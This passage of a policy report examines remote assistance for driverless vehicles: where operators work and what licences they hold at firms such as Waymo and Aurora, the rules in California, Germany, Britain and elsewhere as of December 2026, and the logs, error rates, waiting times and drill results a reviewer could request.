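Aurora said only that the frequency varies. May Mobility refused to give figures, saying that its technology changes too quickly for past rates to predict future ones and that the figures could mislead because companies count sessions differently. These objections have some merit, but regulators could make the figures comparable by defining what counts as a request.

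Waymo was the only company with operators overseas. They make up half of its assistance workforce, and Waymo requires them to hold a local driver's license but not an American one. Motional was the only other company with operators who lacked an American license, a few people whose disabilities prevented them from getting one. Senator Markey's office argues that a foreign license does not show that an operator knows American road rules, and that foreign data laws may apply to overseas centers.

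Waymo replies that it checks every operator's driving history and criminal record, tests them for drugs at hiring and afterward, and assesses their color vision and spatial recognition. Its Event Response Team, which works with emergency services and handles the aftermath of collisions, is entirely in the United States. The Star reports that only this team could move a stopped vehicle. In practice, an operator in the Philippines can also get a stopped car moving by answering a query from the car.

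An American license is weak evidence that an operator can do this job. The operator who gave the wrong answer in Austin worked in Michigan, where the driving test does not cover Texas law on school buses. A test on recorded scenes from the city where the vehicles drive would be better evidence than a license from either country.

An operator's location has little effect on how out of date an answer is when it reaches the vehicle, because the operator's thinking time far exceeds the network delay. Location matters more after a mistake. Miller, who defends remote assistance in general, thinks cross-border work makes accountability and oversight harder. American investigators can interview an operator in Michigan fairly easily, but may need the company's cooperation, or another government's, to interview one abroad. A company could remove much of this difficulty by promising to make its operators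 and their recordings available wherever they work. Koopman also treats accountability as the main question and the operators' location as secondary.

### The rules in December 2026

#### California's motor vehicle regulator

California seems to have the most detailed American rules, which its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the same remote assistant requirements for commercial services as for test vehicles.

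A remote assistant must hold "a valid driver's license". The rule does not specify which country must issue it, and companies must record where each license comes from, so a Philippine license may be enough. The company must train and certify assistants for each type of request, assign them only the types they are certified for, and keep a list of each assistant's certifications. It must also tell the department how it decides how many assistants are on duty, but the rules set no minimum number and no maximum wait.

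The California DMV is much stricter about remote drivers than about remote assistants. Drivers need a state permit, must have held a license for three years and must have a fairly clean driving record, and the company must describe how it prevents fatigue. The section on assistants does not mention fatigue, although people who read traffic lights on a night shift can tire as easily as people who steer. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts, with fatigue training and a way to report tiredness without penalty. If the department agreed with Koopman that releasing a car is driving, the stricter rules would apply to everyone who answers such questions.

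California also requires assistants to be able to bring a vehicle to a controlled stop and keep it stopped. A vehicle that could reject the instruction would not satisfy the rule, so "advice, not control" does not fully describe the job in California. The requirement does not make the assistant a driver under the state's definitions.

To run driverless cars, a company must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system is acceptably safe. The safety case must describe what triggers a request, how long responses take, the average and maximum network delay, and how the company rehearses its plans for incidents. Applicants for driverless testing must also certify that they monitor the connection through a redundant communications network and describe what happens if the connection fails.

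Since July 2026, the testing rules have also covered emergencies. Besides the 30-second limit on answering first responders, they require a company to direct its fleet away from an area within two minutes of receiving an emergency message to avoid it. Neither limit covers how long a car elsewhere waits for a remote answer about a dark traffic signal, so a company could meet both even if its cars waited an hour.

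The department requires a company to show that it can pay court judgments for collisions its vehicles cause, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. This protects an injured person who wins a case, but does not determine whether the operator or the software was at fault. According to Inside Global Tech, police officers can also issue a notice when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours.

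#### California's utilities regulator

The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, mostly relies on the DMV's rules for remote operators. It adopted fuller reporting requirements in November 2024. Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements* says companies must report crashes within one day and must also report stoppages and traffic citations.

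The public may not be able to see these reports. SFMTA told the commission that Waymo's confidentiality claims prevented San Francisco from learning where each stoppage in the blackout happened and how long it lasted. The commission's next set of rules may not help much, because the draft in *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026) covers permits, airports, operating conditions and purpose-built vehicles but has no section on remote assistance.

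#### California's new law on remote operators

Governor Gavin Newsom has signed another California law, SB 1246. It is probably not yet in force, since most such laws take effect on January 1 of the following year, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). CalMatters reports that it requires remote drivers to be in the United States. An early draft applied the same requirements to drivers and assistants, which Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* criticized because the two jobs differ so much. The rule on location and licenses mentions only remote drivers in the summary of the final bill given in Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. This rule probably does not affect Waymo's operators in the Philippines if they are assistants,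 but if pressing "go" counts as driving, they could not do it for cars in California.

The law also requires enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. This would help if the network slowed the answers, but not if there were too few operators. In the earlier staffing example, 40 operators could hold only 40 sessions at once. If the law counts only sessions in progress, a company could comply by providing capacity for those 40 while 600 cars waited.

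California will also fine companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The fine might have applied in the San Francisco case, where an ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, but it would not have applied to the Austin blockage, which lasted less than three minutes.

#### Federal and local proposals

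In March 2026, Senator Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance, and none seem to have been issued since. NHTSA requires crash reports and can demand records in an investigation, as it did over the school buses. In July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to set national standards for keeping driverless vehicles out of the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

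A bill in Washington, DC goes further on staffing. Its November version would let the city limit remote operators' hours and set a ratio of operators to vehicles, according to Rogers (2026) in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*. Limits on hours could reduce errors from fatigue, but a ratio is a poor safeguard against an outage, as in the earlier staffing example, where the fleet had one operator for every 20 cars.

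#### Germany

German law creates a separate role, the technical supervisor, instead of choosing between driver and adviser. Under the Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, this person can switch off a vehicle's automated driving and approve a maneuver that the vehicle proposes. The supervisor must approve a proposed maneuver if the available data allow a judgment and the maneuver would not endanger traffic. The vehicle must not carry out an instructed maneuver that would endanger people.

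The accompanying ordinance, as issued in 2022, requires supervisors to have an engineering or technical qualification, a suitable driver's license and training from the manufacturer. An engineering degree seems excessive for deciding whether a lamp is lit, and requiring one would make it expensive to keep reserve operators for outages. The law requires records of when supervisors approved maneuvers, but sets no ratio of supervisors to vehicles and no response time in seconds. The vehicle's keeper is liable for harm whether or not anyone was at fault, and must also insure the supervisor.

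German law also requires a vehicle that loses its connection to bring itself to a minimal risk condition. This rule is sensible for one vehicle with a broken radio, but in a blackout that disabled the mobile network, it could stop a whole fleet at once, including vehicles that could have crossed safely by themselves.

#### The United Kingdom

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a licensed operator responsible for detecting and dealing with problems on trips without a driver. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A vehicle would probably still meet that definition if a remote person only answered questions.

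Parliament left most details of staffing, qualifications and records to later regulations. The government planned to open a permit scheme for pilot passenger services in spring 2026 and bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, permit conditions are the main controls for now. Under a 2018 act, the insurer pays people injured by a vehicle that was driving itself, then may recover the money from whoever was responsible.

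### What a reviewer should ask for

None of these rules requires a company to show how often its operators wrongly let a car proceed. A regulator, city or insurer reviewing the company should therefore ask for more evidence than the law requires.

| Evidence | California | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question logs | Certification records only | Times at which supervisors released maneuvers | Left to regulations and permits |
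| Both error rates | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Waiting times in a surge | General response times | Not required | Left to regulations and permits |
| Drills | Description of how the company rehearses | Not specified | Left to regulations and permits |
| Rule for late answers | Description of what happens if the connection fails | Minimal risk condition if the connection fails | Left to regulations and permits |

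**Question logs** should run from the moment the car asks until it has crossed. They should include the wording of the question, the answer, the age of the video the answer was based on, and whether the car accepted the answer. Aurora's recordings begin when an operator opens the request, so they may leave out the time a truck spent waiting. Its protocols also require a safety analysis after a crash during an active session, but if a session closes when the operator answers, a crash five seconds later might not trigger one. California's required data recorder stores sensor data for the 30 seconds before a collision, which may not go back far enough to include the question, and a wrong crossing without a collision does not trigger it.

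A company should report **error rates** separately for wrong permissions and wrong refusals, along with the number of test scenes, how it chose them, and the results for scenes with officers and school buses. The rates should also cover crossings where the car did not ask an operator. Otherwise, the company could improve its operators' results by not sending them hard cases.

**Waiting times** should come from the worst hour of a real outage or drill. If a car waits ten minutes and then proceeds without an answer, the company should count that as a ten-minute wait, because an average of only the answered requests would leave it out. The reviewer also needs the longest waits, since the average can be 30 seconds even when a few cars have blocked a bus for half an hour.

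**Drill reports** should give the results as well as the plan, including how many wrong permissions operators gave under pressure and the size of the fleet at the time. Fleet size matters because a drill for 3,000 cars is weak evidence of how operators would perform with a fleet of 8,000.

**The rule for late answers** should specify what the car does after each interval without a reply, when an answer expires, and whether the car may still act on a late answer. Aurora says that if nobody responds, its truck makes a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. The reviewer should ask what the truck does at an intersection, where there may be nowhere to pull off.

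Companies have some reason to keep their software and screen designs secret, but totals of questions, errors and waiting times reveal little about either. A regulator could publish those totals and examine individual cases in private. The reviewer, not the company, should pick a sample of requests from the worst hour of the last outage and follow each one through the logs and video.
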